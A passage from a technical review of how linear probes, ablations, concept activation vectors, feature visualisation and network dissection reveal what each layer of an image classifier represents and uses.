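The two groups also disagree about the cause. Masarczyk and colleagues attribute it to excess parameters, while Harun and colleagues give those a minor role. In their comparison, the share did fall from 87.2% in an 11-layer VGG variant to 62.8% in a ResNet-34, which has more than twice as many parameters per training image. But the networks also differ in depth and design, so the comparison can't settle the question.

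Among eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, most had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. The plateau and the fall therefore seem typical of deep networks trained on small images with few classes, and aren't a safe assumption for networks trained on ImageNet. This is compatible with Uselis and Oh's results, because Harun and colleagues trained their probes on each new dataset, whereas Uselis and Oh's zero-shot probes were trained on the original data and tested on new data.

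More recently, *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (Mercier and Santin, 2026) divided VGG-19 and a vision transformer into five blocks each and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing the top blocks one at a time. Accuracy usually peaked with one or two blocks removed, and VGG-19 lost less at its last layer than the transformer did. However, the readout was a nonlinear kernel method that predicts each image's class from its 100 nearest training images, so it depends on distances that a linear probe can ignore. For this reason, and because the results on the full training set come from a single run, the study only weakly supports a late fall in linear accuracy.

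Text transformers show a similar pattern. Across 25 models, Batra and colleagues found that the best layer was often not the last and that it depended on the readout. 61.1% of runs peaked in early layers when the probe used the average over all positions, while 66.8% peaked in late layers when it used a single summary position.

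## What high accuracy does and does not show about abstraction

Even when a pooled probe predicts the class more accurately from late layers than from early ones, the network may still retain some details that don't matter for the class, and it may not base its answer on the information the probe uses.

### Position, size and pose across depth

The ventral stream is the chain of brain areas that recognises objects. According to the standard account, its late areas respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears, so the object's position should be harder to decode from activity in these areas than in earlier ones. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) tested this account in monkeys and in a convolutional network. They used pictures of 64 objects from eight categories, shown at random positions, sizes and angles in front of unrelated photographs.

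Yamins (2025) reports in *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream* that linear readouts of an object's category, horizontal position, size and rotation all improved from each of the network's six layers to the next. Position also became easier to read out during training, although the network was learning only to categorise. In monkeys, the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late area, supported better readouts of every property than the middle area V4 or a model of the early area V1.

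The order reversed for striped patches on a plain background, where the V1 model gave the best readouts of position and orientation. An early filter's response to stripes on grey also shows where they are. When a plane appears in front of a street scene, early filters respond to edges everywhere, and finding the plane requires knowing which edges belong to it. Yamins concludes that properties like position are not really low-level when objects and backgrounds are complex.

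More recent recordings gave similar results. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* compared monkeys with and without object training, and found that linear decoders read an object's vertical position 20.5% better from IT in the trained monkeys. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (Karami, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans to decode which of two orientations a full-screen grating had. Accuracy was about 66% in V1 and 60% in the most anterior part of IT, compared with 50% by chance. Within IT, the places that responded to several categories carried more orientation information than those that strongly preferred one, and convolutional networks showed the same pattern.

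Training can also make properties that are irrelevant to the task harder to decode. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images in which ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours varied independently. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of the three properties, then fitted linear probes for all three to the upper layers. The probes decoded the trained property more accurately than in an untrained network, unless accuracy there was already 100%. Accuracy for the other two properties fell but stayed above chance.

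In AlexNet, accuracy for the irrelevant properties also fell from the last convolutional layer through the fully connected ones. It fell in the untrained network too, so the fall with depth isn't evidence that training removed anything. The layers also differ greatly in size. AlexNet's last convolutional output normally has 9,216 values, while Hermann and Lampinen narrowed the fully connected layers to 29 units each.

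Relevant properties didn't always stay readable either. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly readable from AlexNet's layers, but shape was harder to read from two of them than before training. Colour was already the easiest property to read in the untrained network.

The two studies are compatible because Hong and colleagues compared how readable a property was across layers, while Hermann and Lampinen compared the same layers with and without training. They also used different images. Separating an object from a cluttered background probably makes its position easier to read as a by-product, whereas the colour of a lone shape is already readable before training, so training can improve it little.

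### Comparing curves for several sets of labels

Measuring what happens to irrelevant detail requires labels for that detail. A useful set of labels includes the class (terrier or sports car), a coarse category (animal or vehicle), at least one nuisance property that shouldn't affect the class (size or viewing angle), and a simple image property such as average brightness. All the probes use the same stored features, so adding labels takes little extra computing time.

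The labels must vary independently of one another. If elephants fill the frame in most photographs and mice don't, a probe for size can succeed by recognising animals. Rendered objects solve this problem because each class can appear equally often at every size and angle and against every kind of background. Shape is harder to separate from category, since objects of the same category tend to look alike. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used image sets in which the two vary independently. They found category information independent of shape, and it peaked at the last fully connected layer in every network they tested.

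Chance levels also have to be taken into account. With accuracy *a* and chance accuracy *a*₀, a common scale is

$$s = \frac{a - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

An accuracy of 70% gives *s* = 0.67 for ten equally common classes, 0.60 for four size ranges and 0.40 for a yes-or-no property. Using *s* doesn't make the tasks equally hard, so the direction of each curve is more informative than its height. For example, a higher curve for the coarse category doesn't show that the network works from general to specific, because anyone who can tell a terrier from a sports car can also tell an animal from a vehicle.

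If the class curve rises and the size curve falls below its untrained baseline, the layers may be discarding size. If both rise, as in Hong and colleagues' network, the loss of size information can't explain why class becomes easier to read out. Size and angle are better choices than position for a pooled probe, because spatial averaging can remove some of the position information before it reaches the probe.

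### Testing invariance

A probe that sees every object at every size during training can learn one set of cues for small dogs and another for large ones. A stricter test fits the class probe at some sizes and tests it at others:

1. Show every object at several sizes, and keep some objects or views of each class for testing.
2. Fit a class probe on small objects only, and test it on new small objects and on large ones.
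3. Fit another probe on all sizes, and test it on the same large objects.
4. Swap small and large, and repeat at every layer.

Suppose the probe fitted on small objects scores 80% on small ones and 45% on large ones, while the probe fitted on all sizes scores 78% on large ones. The layer then makes the class readable at both sizes, but the cues that work for small objects don't carry over to large ones. Without the all-sizes probe from step 3, the 45% could just mean that large objects are harder to recognise. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* used this test on rats and reports that LL, a later visual area than V1, made objects more linearly separable than V1 did and supported better generalisation to new views.

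The same test across positions is much less informative for pooled features. Shifting an object hardly changes a feature map's mean, so a probe trained on pooled features should transfer well even at the first layer of an untrained network. Changing the object's size affects the mean more, because an object twice as wide covers four times the area and its fine texture becomes coarse texture that activates other filters.

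Good transfer shows that the probe's decision is invariant, but not that the layer is. Lindsey and Issa, in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, distinguish invariance from factorisation, in which a layer keeps other properties along directions perpendicular to those that carry identity, as with the robots whose arms vary without affecting their class. Fitting a second probe for size helps to tell the cases apart:

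| Class probe transfers to new sizes | Size is readable | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The layer has discarded size or stores it nonlinearly |
| Yes | Yes | The layer keeps size along directions the class probe doesn't use |
| No | Yes | Size and class share directions |
| No | No | Size changes the features in a way that no single linear readout captures |

Distances between feature vectors can show how much size affects a layer without the need for a probe. The measure is the average distance between two pictures of the same object at different sizes, divided by the average distance between pictures of different objects at the same size. A ratio near 0 means that size hardly affects the layer's features. If the ratio is 0.8 and the class probe still transfers well, the features vary a lot with size, but in ways that have little effect on the probe's output.

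### Why a probe can read what the network ignores

Suppose a layer has two features, one that measures fur and one that measures blue sky, and the network's classifier gives fur a weight of 1 and sky a weight of 0. A probe can detect blue sky perfectly from this layer, even though changing the sky feature doesn't change the network's output.

Real networks have room for many such features. ResNet-50's classifier computes 1,000 class scores, *Wh* + *b*, from 2,048 pooled features. If *v* is a vector for which *Wv* = 0, then

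$$W(h+v) + b = Wh + b$$

so adding *v* changes none of the scores. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns has at least 1,048 independent directions of this kind, which together form its null space. A probe on the same features can use all of them. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, build readouts that use only these directions, though they note that nothing guarantees they contain useful information. For earlier layers there is no such simple formula, because later rectifiers and convolutions can ignore a direction for some images and use it for others.

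Unlearning methods try to make a trained network forget a class. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a linear probe recognised the class to be forgotten with 98.2% accuracy before unlearning. Several methods then appeared successful judging by the network's output, but a probe could still recover the class from the network's features. Retraining the network without the class removed this linear separability.

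High probe accuracy and influence on the output can occur in different layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. It replaced the activations at chosen positions with those from another image, a method called patching, and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the middle layers, patching the positions containing objects changed the prediction, although a probe could read the count there only weakly. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count at those positions, but patching them had no effect. At the transformer's summary position, probe accuracy reached about 90% by the middle layers, but patching changed the prediction only in the last layers. In both cases, probe accuracy alone would have misidentified the layers where these positions influence the prediction.

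### Deleting class-selective channels

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the channels that respond most selectively to one class are the ones a network needs. They averaged each feature map over space, as global average pooling does, and computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

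Here μ_max is the channel's mean response to its preferred class and μ_−max is its mean response to all other classes. A channel that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A channel that responds only to dogs scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

They then deleted one channel at a time, by setting its feature map to zero, and measured how much the loss on test images changed. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between selectivity and the effect of deletion was −0.428, so deleting more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, deleting highly selective channels did no more damage than deleting unselective ones. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits,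 the correlation was only 0.095. The results were similar when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for channels that distinguish several classes.

Selectivity rose with depth in both convolutional networks, as probe accuracy does, but deletions had larger effects in early layers. A channel's class preference, or a large weight in a pooled probe, is therefore a poor guide to how much the network relies on that channel.

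However, the damage measure averages over all classes, which can hide the importance of a channel that matters for only one. If a channel matters only for pianos, deleting it affects one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and barely changes the average loss. Reporting the damage separately for each channel's preferred class would reveal this effect. Morcos and colleagues also measured selectivity only for classes, and they say their results may not carry over to selectivity for features such as curves or textures. Ukita (2018) found that deleting channels with a strong preference for one orientation reduced accuracy more than deleting those with a weak preference.

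Later work questioned whether deleting one channel at a time could show whether selectivity helps a network. Leavitt and Morcos recount in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that a follow-up confirmed the result for single deletions, but that selectivity appeared to help when many units were deleted together. If several channels carry the same information, deleting any one of them has little effect. Single deletions also can't show whether a network needs to develop selective channels, so Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that discouraged selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their finding that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that in some cases it makes them worse.

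### Removing what the probe reads

To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from a layer, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the output changes. For a yes-or-no property, the procedure is:

1. Fit the probe, and convert its weights back to the scale of the original features. If the features were standardised, divide each weight by that feature's standard deviation.
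2. Remove the direction from the activations at every position.
3. Fit a new probe to the altered features to see whether the property is still readable.
4. Measure how often the network's prediction changes on test images, and how much its class scores change.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 4 with at least 200 random directions whose removal alters the activations by about the same amount.

*Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of sequence models, warns that skipping the conversion in step 1 means removing a different direction from the one the probe used. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10 and the probe gives both a weight of 1. On the original scale the weights are 10 and 0.1, so the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the first feature.

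A pooled probe's direction has to be removed from the feature maps, because the next layer reads those and not their averages. Let *a*(*i*, *j*) be the vector of all channel values at one position, *u* the converted direction scaled to length 1, and μ the average pooled vector over the training images. The altered activations are

$$a'(i,j) = a(i,j) - \big(u \cdot (a(i,j) - \mu)\big)\,u$$

Averaging over positions now gives every image the same pooled value along *u*, so the original probe's answer is the same for all of them. A property with *K* values needs up to *K* − 1 directions. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes that could be 999, more than the 256 channels in ResNet-50's first stage, so the test works best for properties with few values.

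Deleting the highest-weighted channels is a simpler version. Barez and colleagues recount that Dalvi and colleagues (2019) used a probe's weights this way to find individual neurons that had learned a concept. The ranking should use the weights on standardised features, so that differences in scale don't affect it. The control is to delete the same number of randomly chosen channels from the same layer, ideally ones with similar average activity.

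Step 4 has to measure the network's output, not the probe's. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probed a vision transformer for how far away each part of a scene is. Removing the probe's direction raised the error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%. But this appears to be the probe's error, and the probe is bound to do worse without its direction. The result indicates where the probe found information about distance, but not whether the transformer uses it.

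If a probe direction has a larger effect than all 200 random directions, the *p*-value is about 1/201, or 0.005. *Refit the Probe* reports this outcome, but also reports that a property could remain readable after a single direction was removed. Without step 3, a researcher who saw no change in the output might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the property.

Two recent studies of language models got very different results from such tests. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a probe's direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. The study also split the activations into 16,384 learned features and removed 16 at a time. Removing the 16 most closely aligned with the probe changed 6.8% of answers, removing 16 chosen for both alignment and influence on the output changed 12.1%, and removing random features changed 0.7%. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*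 (2026) traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the model's output. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing features that contributed only to the probe changed none of the model's top predictions, while removing those that contributed only to the output changed all of them. The second group was nearly twice as large on average, but that alone would hardly explain the contrast.

### Removing all linear traces

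Amnesic probing extends the test by removing a property until no linear probe can find it. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until new probes do no better than chance. Each round also removes some unrelated information, so a change in the output may come from that loss rather than from removing the property.

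Mean projection removes fewer directions. It computes the average feature vector for each value of the property and removes only the directions in which those averages differ, which is a single direction for a yes-or-no property. Once the averages are equal, no linear probe can have a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess. Because cross-entropy is convex, a probe's average loss on each group of images is at least its loss at the group's average vector. That vector is now the same for all groups, so giving its prediction to every image would do at least as well. A related method, LEACE, also makes the averages equal, but with the smallest possible change to the activations.

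*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE in three tests. In two of them, random removal damaged the main task more than INLP did, so the damage from INLP couldn't be attributed to the missing property. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE. When the researchers gave the property back to the altered model as an extra input, performance also recovered better after these two methods than after INLP. Restoring the property in this way is a control worth using in vision too, because a loss that doesn't recover probably came from damage to other information.

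### Concept activation vectors

Removal shows what happens when a property disappears. Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, show what happens when there is slightly more of it. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random other pictures, and fits a linear classifier that tells their activations apart in one layer. The vector *v* is that classifier's direction, pointing towards stripes. The sensitivity of the zebra score *f* to stripes in one image is the directional derivative

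$$S = \nabla f(a) \cdot v$$

which says how fast the score would rise if the activations *a* moved a little along *v*. The summary score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. To rule out luck, the researcher repeats the procedure with different random pictures and compares the scores with those of vectors fitted to random pictures alone.

Unlike a probe, this method links the concept to a particular output, and the concept needs no label in the network's training data. For a pooled vector, the derivative must measure the effect of the same small change at every position of the map. The method is not very informative at ResNet-50's final pooled layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the features. The derivative there is the same for every image, so the summary score, which is the share of images with positive *S*, can only be 0% or 100%. At any layer, this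 share counts a tiny positive sensitivity as much as a large one, so the average size of *S* should be reported with it.

### When removal misleads

The best linear readout of a property can include channels that carry no information about it on their own. Suppose channel A is the amount of stripes plus some noise, and channel B is the same noise alone. The best readout is A − B, which cancels the noise. Removing that direction replaces both channels with their average, so B now contains half of the stripes signal. This changes the output of a network that uses only B, even though that network never used stripes. A concept activation vector has the same problem, since moving along A − B lowers B. Mean projection avoids it here because the averages for striped and plain images differ only in A.

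Redundancy causes the opposite error. If ten channels are copies of each other and the next layer responds when any of them is active, deleting nine of them changes nothing. A ranking by probe weight may also miss them, because the penalty on squared weights leaves each copy with only a tenth of the weight. To handle exact copies, a researcher can group strongly correlated channels and delete whole groups. For looser redundancy, they can delete 1, 2, 4, 8 and more channels and plot the damage alongside the damage from deleting random sets of the same sizes.

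Altered activations can also be unlike anything the later layers received in training. Projecting out a direction can make values negative after a rectifier, which never happens normally. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a channel with its average did more damage than setting it to zero, probably because many channels are zero for most images. If a channel is 20 for one image in 20 and otherwise 0, its average is 1, a value that no image produces. Swapping in the channel's map from another image keeps each map realistic, although the combination of maps may still be unusual. Random removals of equal size also help here, since they disturb the activations in similar ways.

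An unchanged output also doesn't prove that the later layers ignore the removed property, even when a refitted probe is at chance. The removal methods erase only what a linear readout can find, but the later layers have rectifiers and may still recover the property from nonlinear traces. Fitting a small nonlinear probe to the altered features shows whether such traces remain.

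## Comparison with feature visualisation

A pooled probe measures how well all the channels of a layer together predict a given label. Feature visualisation usually starts from a single channel and needs no label. It produces pictures of what makes the channel respond, and a person then proposes a name for what the pictures have in common. Probe accuracy doesn't show what any one channel detects, and it can't be estimated from the pictures.

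### The main techniques

The simplest technique is to look at real photographs. A researcher runs a large collection through the network, ranks the images by a channel's response and looks at the top few. For comparison with a pooled probe, the right value to rank by is the mean of the feature map, because the probe uses that number. The weakness of photographs is that features come in bundles. If the top nine images all show dogs, the channel may respond to whole faces or only to eyes, an example that Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

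Deconvolution shows which parts of a photograph drove a response. Zeiler and Fergus applied it to a whole network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The method keeps one strong activation, sets all others in the layer to zero, and works backwards to the pixels. At a max-pooling step, it returns the value to the position where the maximum was and fills the rest of the block with zeros. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally. The result resembles a fragment of the photograph in which the influential parts stand out. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches with the strongest activations seemed to have little in common until their reconstructions showed the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus concede that the method shows only a single activation, not the joint activity of a layer.

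A third technique, activation maximisation, creates an image from scratch. Starting from random noise, it changes the pixels step by step to increase the channel's response:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; h_c(x) - \beta R(x)$$

Here *h* is the pooled feature of channel *c*, *R* is a regulariser and β sets its strength. Without a regulariser the images look noisy, so *R* might penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels. The images therefore depend partly on what the person choosing *R* thinks an image should look like.

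The image that maximises a channel's response can also differ from what the channel normally responds to. The filter described earlier, which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, has its highest pooled value after the rectifier for a pattern of the finest possible stripes. In photographs, the same channel mostly responds to the edges of ordinary objects.

The last technique, inversion, pictures a whole layer at once. It looks for an image whose activations match those of a given photograph *x*₀:

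$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2 + \beta R(x)$$

If Φ stands for all the activations of a layer, details the layer has discarded come back wrong or blurred. If Φ stands for the pooled features, the result also shows what pooling discards. Gatys and colleagues made their textures in a similar way, by matching Gram matrices. Another version trains a second network to turn activations back into images. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) report in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* that early layers preserve photographic detail and later layers preserve increasingly invariant content. They add that a reconstructed image mixes the effects of every layer below with the inversion method's assumptions about natural images.

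### Pictures and classifiers from the same network

Zeiler and Fergus visualised the layers of one ImageNet network and also trained linear support vector machines on them, so the two methods can be compared directly. The support vector machines classified objects from two other datasets, Caltech-101 with 30 training images per class and Caltech-256 with 60.

| Layer | What the pictured channels respond to | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
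|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | Corners, combinations of edges and colours | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | Textures such as mesh, and text | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | Parts typical of a class, such as dog faces and birds' legs | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | Whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | – | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Feature visualisation and classifier accuracy put the five convolutional layers in the same order. The classifiers probably used whole feature maps. If so, the number of inputs fell from about 290,000 after the first layer to 9,216 after the fifth and 4,096 after the seventh, so channel count is unlikely to explain the rise in accuracy. Caltech-101 had only about 3,000 training images, so overfitting may even have lowered the early layers' scores.

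The sizes of the steps agree less well. In the pictures, the move from textures to dog faces between layers 3 and 4 looks like a major advance, but it adds only 4.3 and 5.3 points, the smallest gains among the convolutional layers. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 adds 21.4 and 15.0 points, although layer 2's pictures show nothing more advanced than corners and coloured edges. Combinations of simple features evidently help a lot in telling objects apart. The step to whole objects at layer 5 is large by both measures.

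The gain in accuracy from layer 5 to layer 7 depends on the task. It is 6.1 points on Caltech-256, but on Caltech-101 the difference is small and within the error margins. Nobody could have predicted this from pictures of the channels, because the channels are the same in both cases.

Zeiler and Fergus used feature visualisation to improve AlexNet. Their pictures of its first two layers showed few filters for patterns of medium fineness in the first layer and distortions in the second, which they traced to the first layer's stride of 4. They shrank the first layer's filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and halved the stride. The share of validation images whose correct class was missing from the top five predictions fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. A probe's accuracy might have shown that an early layer was weak, but not what to change.

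### Counting channels that match named concepts

A person who looks at nine pictures can find a pattern in almost anything. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person with a fixed test. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each channel they chose a threshold that only 0.5% of its values exceed across the whole collection. They enlarged each feature map to the size of its image and compared the region above the threshold, *M*, with the region *L* that people had marked for a concept:

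$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The sums run over the images. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04. This is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

They checked the labels against human judgement on an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Raters first identified the channels with a description that people agreed on. A longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues' *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), divides these channels by type. The middle columns give percentages of all the channels in the layer.

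| Layer | Channels | People agree on a description | Colour or texture | Object | Automatic label fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 55 (57%) | 2 (2%) | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 98 (38%) | 22 (9%) | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 108 (28%) | 109 (28%) | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 91 (24%) | 127 (33%) | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 35 (14%) | 114 (45%) | 71% |

The shift from colours and textures to objects matches what Zeiler and Fergus saw. The fifth layer has fewer object channels than the fourth, but their share is larger because it has fewer channels overall. The last column gives the share of describable channels for which raters accepted the automatic label. Raters rejected most of the labels in the first layer, so the method's counts are least trustworthy there.

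The most informative experiment for a comparison with probes is a rotation. Bau and colleagues took the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer and replaced them with 256 random mixtures, using a matrix *Q* that preserves all lengths and angles. The number of different concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. A linear probe can undo the rotation completely, because

$$W h = (W Q^{\top})(Q h)$$

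and the new weights have the same sum of squares as the old ones, so the regularisation penalty doesn't change either. Averaging over space doesn't interfere, since it treats every channel alike. Two networks could therefore have the same accuracy curve even if one had five times as many nameable concepts as the other.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a network can use rotated features. They started with an AlexNet that classified 365 kinds of scene with 50.3% accuracy, froze its convolutional layers and retrained the layers above. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original channels and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

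Ordinary changes to a network can also alter the number of concepts with a matching channel while barely changing accuracy. Adding batch normalisation clearly reduced the number of matched concepts but left accuracy about the same (50.5% against 50.0%). In another variant, Bau and colleagues put GAP before the classifier and tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 channels. Many more concepts then had a matching channel, although accuracy was half a point lower than in the standard network. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few new concepts.

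Networks with more object detectors also tended to give better features for linear classifiers on new tasks. But the networks trained with labels and those trained without them form two separate clusters, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the clusters.

### Testing whether the pictures help people

A picture explains a channel only if it lets someone predict what the channel will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could make such predictions. Participants saw reference images for one channel of an Inception V1 network, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The channel's response was measured as the mean of its feature map, so participants were in effect predicting a pooled feature.

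The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images as references, compared with 50% for guessing. With strongly activating photographs they reached 92% and answered faster. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople. Channels that researchers had picked for their clarity were not significantly easier than random ones, although critics had suspected that publications show only the most readable channels.

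These figures are close to a best case, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. Zimmermann and colleagues set a harder task using two copies of a strongly activating photograph. They covered the part that reduced the channel's response most in one copy and the part that reduced it least in the other, then asked participants which copy still activated the channel more. This tests the main claim for optimised images, that they isolate the cause of a response while photographs only show what accompanies it.

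People who saw optimised images scored about 67% accuracy, and those who saw photographs or a mixture of the two scored 66% to 67%. People who saw no reference images scored 60%. Reference images therefore raised accuracy by only about seven points, and optimised images had no measurable advantage over photographs.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) is about a separate problem, which is that visualisations can be made to mislead deliberately. Suppose someone adds to a network a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the noise-like images that optimisation passes through. The circuit lets a channel respond to wheels in photographs as before, but makes it respond to a pattern of feathers in all other images. The optimised image would then show feathers, while the strongly activating photographs would still show wheels. The network's behaviour on photographs and the accuracy of any probe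 would be unchanged.

Supporters of feature visualisation can accept much of this evidence. In a 2020 article quoted by Borowski and colleagues, Chris Olah and co-authors, who developed the optimised images in both studies, hold that features "can be rigorously studied and understood". On this view, a picture only suggests a hypothesis, and researchers then study the network at length and keep the hypothesis until something refutes it. Supporters can also point to the occlusion tests of Zeiler and Fergus, in which the channel's response fell sharply when they covered the part of a photograph that appeared in the reconstruction. They could also object that the first study unfairly favoured photographs because its test images were photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that the aim is to explain how a network treats natural images.

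That answer is convincing for pooled probes, which researchers nearly always fit to photographs. The supporters' case holds for long studies that combine several kinds of evidence, but it doesn't justify naming a channel after a single optimised image.

### How much of its input a layer preserves

Inverting a whole network shows what has disappeared by a given layer, but not which layer discarded it. Spiridonov and colleagues measured each layer separately. At every convolution they sampled the patches that the filters read, one per image from 40,000 images, and fitted a linear decoder that reconstructs a patch from the layer's output at that position. They scored it on 8,000 other images with

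$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(X, \hat{X})}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where *X* is the patch and *X̂* its reconstruction. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average patch. Like a probe, the decoder measures what a simple readout can recover, so a stronger one might recover more.

In seven of the nine ImageNet networks tested, including ResNet-50, the score for filters larger than 1 × 1 fell from close to 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. Class labels usually become easier to decode over the same layers, which fits the view that layers discard detail while making the class more accessible.

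Depth is often a poor predictor of the scores, though. They depended more consistently on the number of directions in which the patches vary, relative to the number of output channels. Four convolutions in the second stage of ResNet-50 all compress patches of 1,152 values into 128 channels, but their scores were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The patches entering the second convolution varied in about half as many directions as those entering the others, so there was less information to lose.

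Most of the loss comes from the shape of the layer and the patches it receives, rather than from training. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced a layer's weights with random ones and fed it the same patches, the average score in ResNet-50 changed by only 0.003. Across 13 trained networks, the difference between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 to +0.039.

A high score late in a network can be a sign of heavy compression in earlier layers. In the last layer of a VGG16, the score was 0.98 after training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Random weights gave almost the same difference, so it came from the layer's inputs. This fits Masarczyk and colleagues' finding that late activations in VGG-19 vary in about as many directions as there are classes. When only a few directions are left, the next layer can easily pass them on.

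### Concepts spread over several channels

Zhou and colleagues note that no method that looks at single channels can identify a concept that several channels represent jointly. Suppose one channel responds to cats and cars, and another to cats and boats. A cat then produces the activations (1, 1), a car (1, 0) and a boat (0, 1). Judged by the photographs that activate it strongly, each channel would look confusing, although the two together distinguish all three concepts.

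Sparse autoencoders look for such combinations. They are small networks that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model, and although they are best known from work on language models, they also suit convolutional vision models, where every position of a feature map supplies one vector *a* of channel values. The autoencoder turns this vector into a longer list of features *f* and reconstructs it from them:

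$$f = \max(0, E a + e), \qquad \hat{a} = D f + d$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the features, so that only a few are active at once. Each column of *D* is a direction across channels, usually of length 1. In the example, the autoencoder could describe a cat as a car plus a boat, with two features of size 1 and a penalty of 2. A separate cat feature along (1, 1) needs a size of only 1.41, so its penalty is lower.

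Using the autoencoder's features can also change what pooling preserves. Suppose one map has a cat at one position and nothing at the other, and a second map has a car at one position and a boat at the other. Both channels average 0.5 in both maps, so no probe on the pooled channels can tell the maps apart. The cat feature, however, averages 0.71 in the first map and 0 in the second. A probe on the autoencoder's pooled features may therefore succeed where a probe on the pooled channels fails, for the same reason that a rectifier before pooling helps.

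A probe trained on the autoencoder's features no longer measures the layer alone, because the autoencoder adds a nonlinear step. The probe may also have many times more inputs, so the controls for channel count are needed here too. An untrained baseline should have its own autoencoder of the same size. The features still need names, and each proposed name needs the same checks as a name for an ordinary channel.

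### Combining probes and pictures

A probe can narrow thousands of channels down to a few that are worth looking at, and pictures can then suggest what those channels detect:

1. Fit pooled probes for the property at every layer and choose a layer with the validation images.
2. List the channels with the highest weights on standardised features, together with any channels that correlate strongly with them.
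3. For each, look at strongly activating photographs from a separate collection, along with some that activate it moderately or hardly at all.
4. Write down a proposed meaning, and test it on new images.

The weights in step 2 are only a starting point. For two standardised channels and a probe fitted by least squares, the weight of the first is

$$w_1 = \frac{r_1 - \rho\, r_2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

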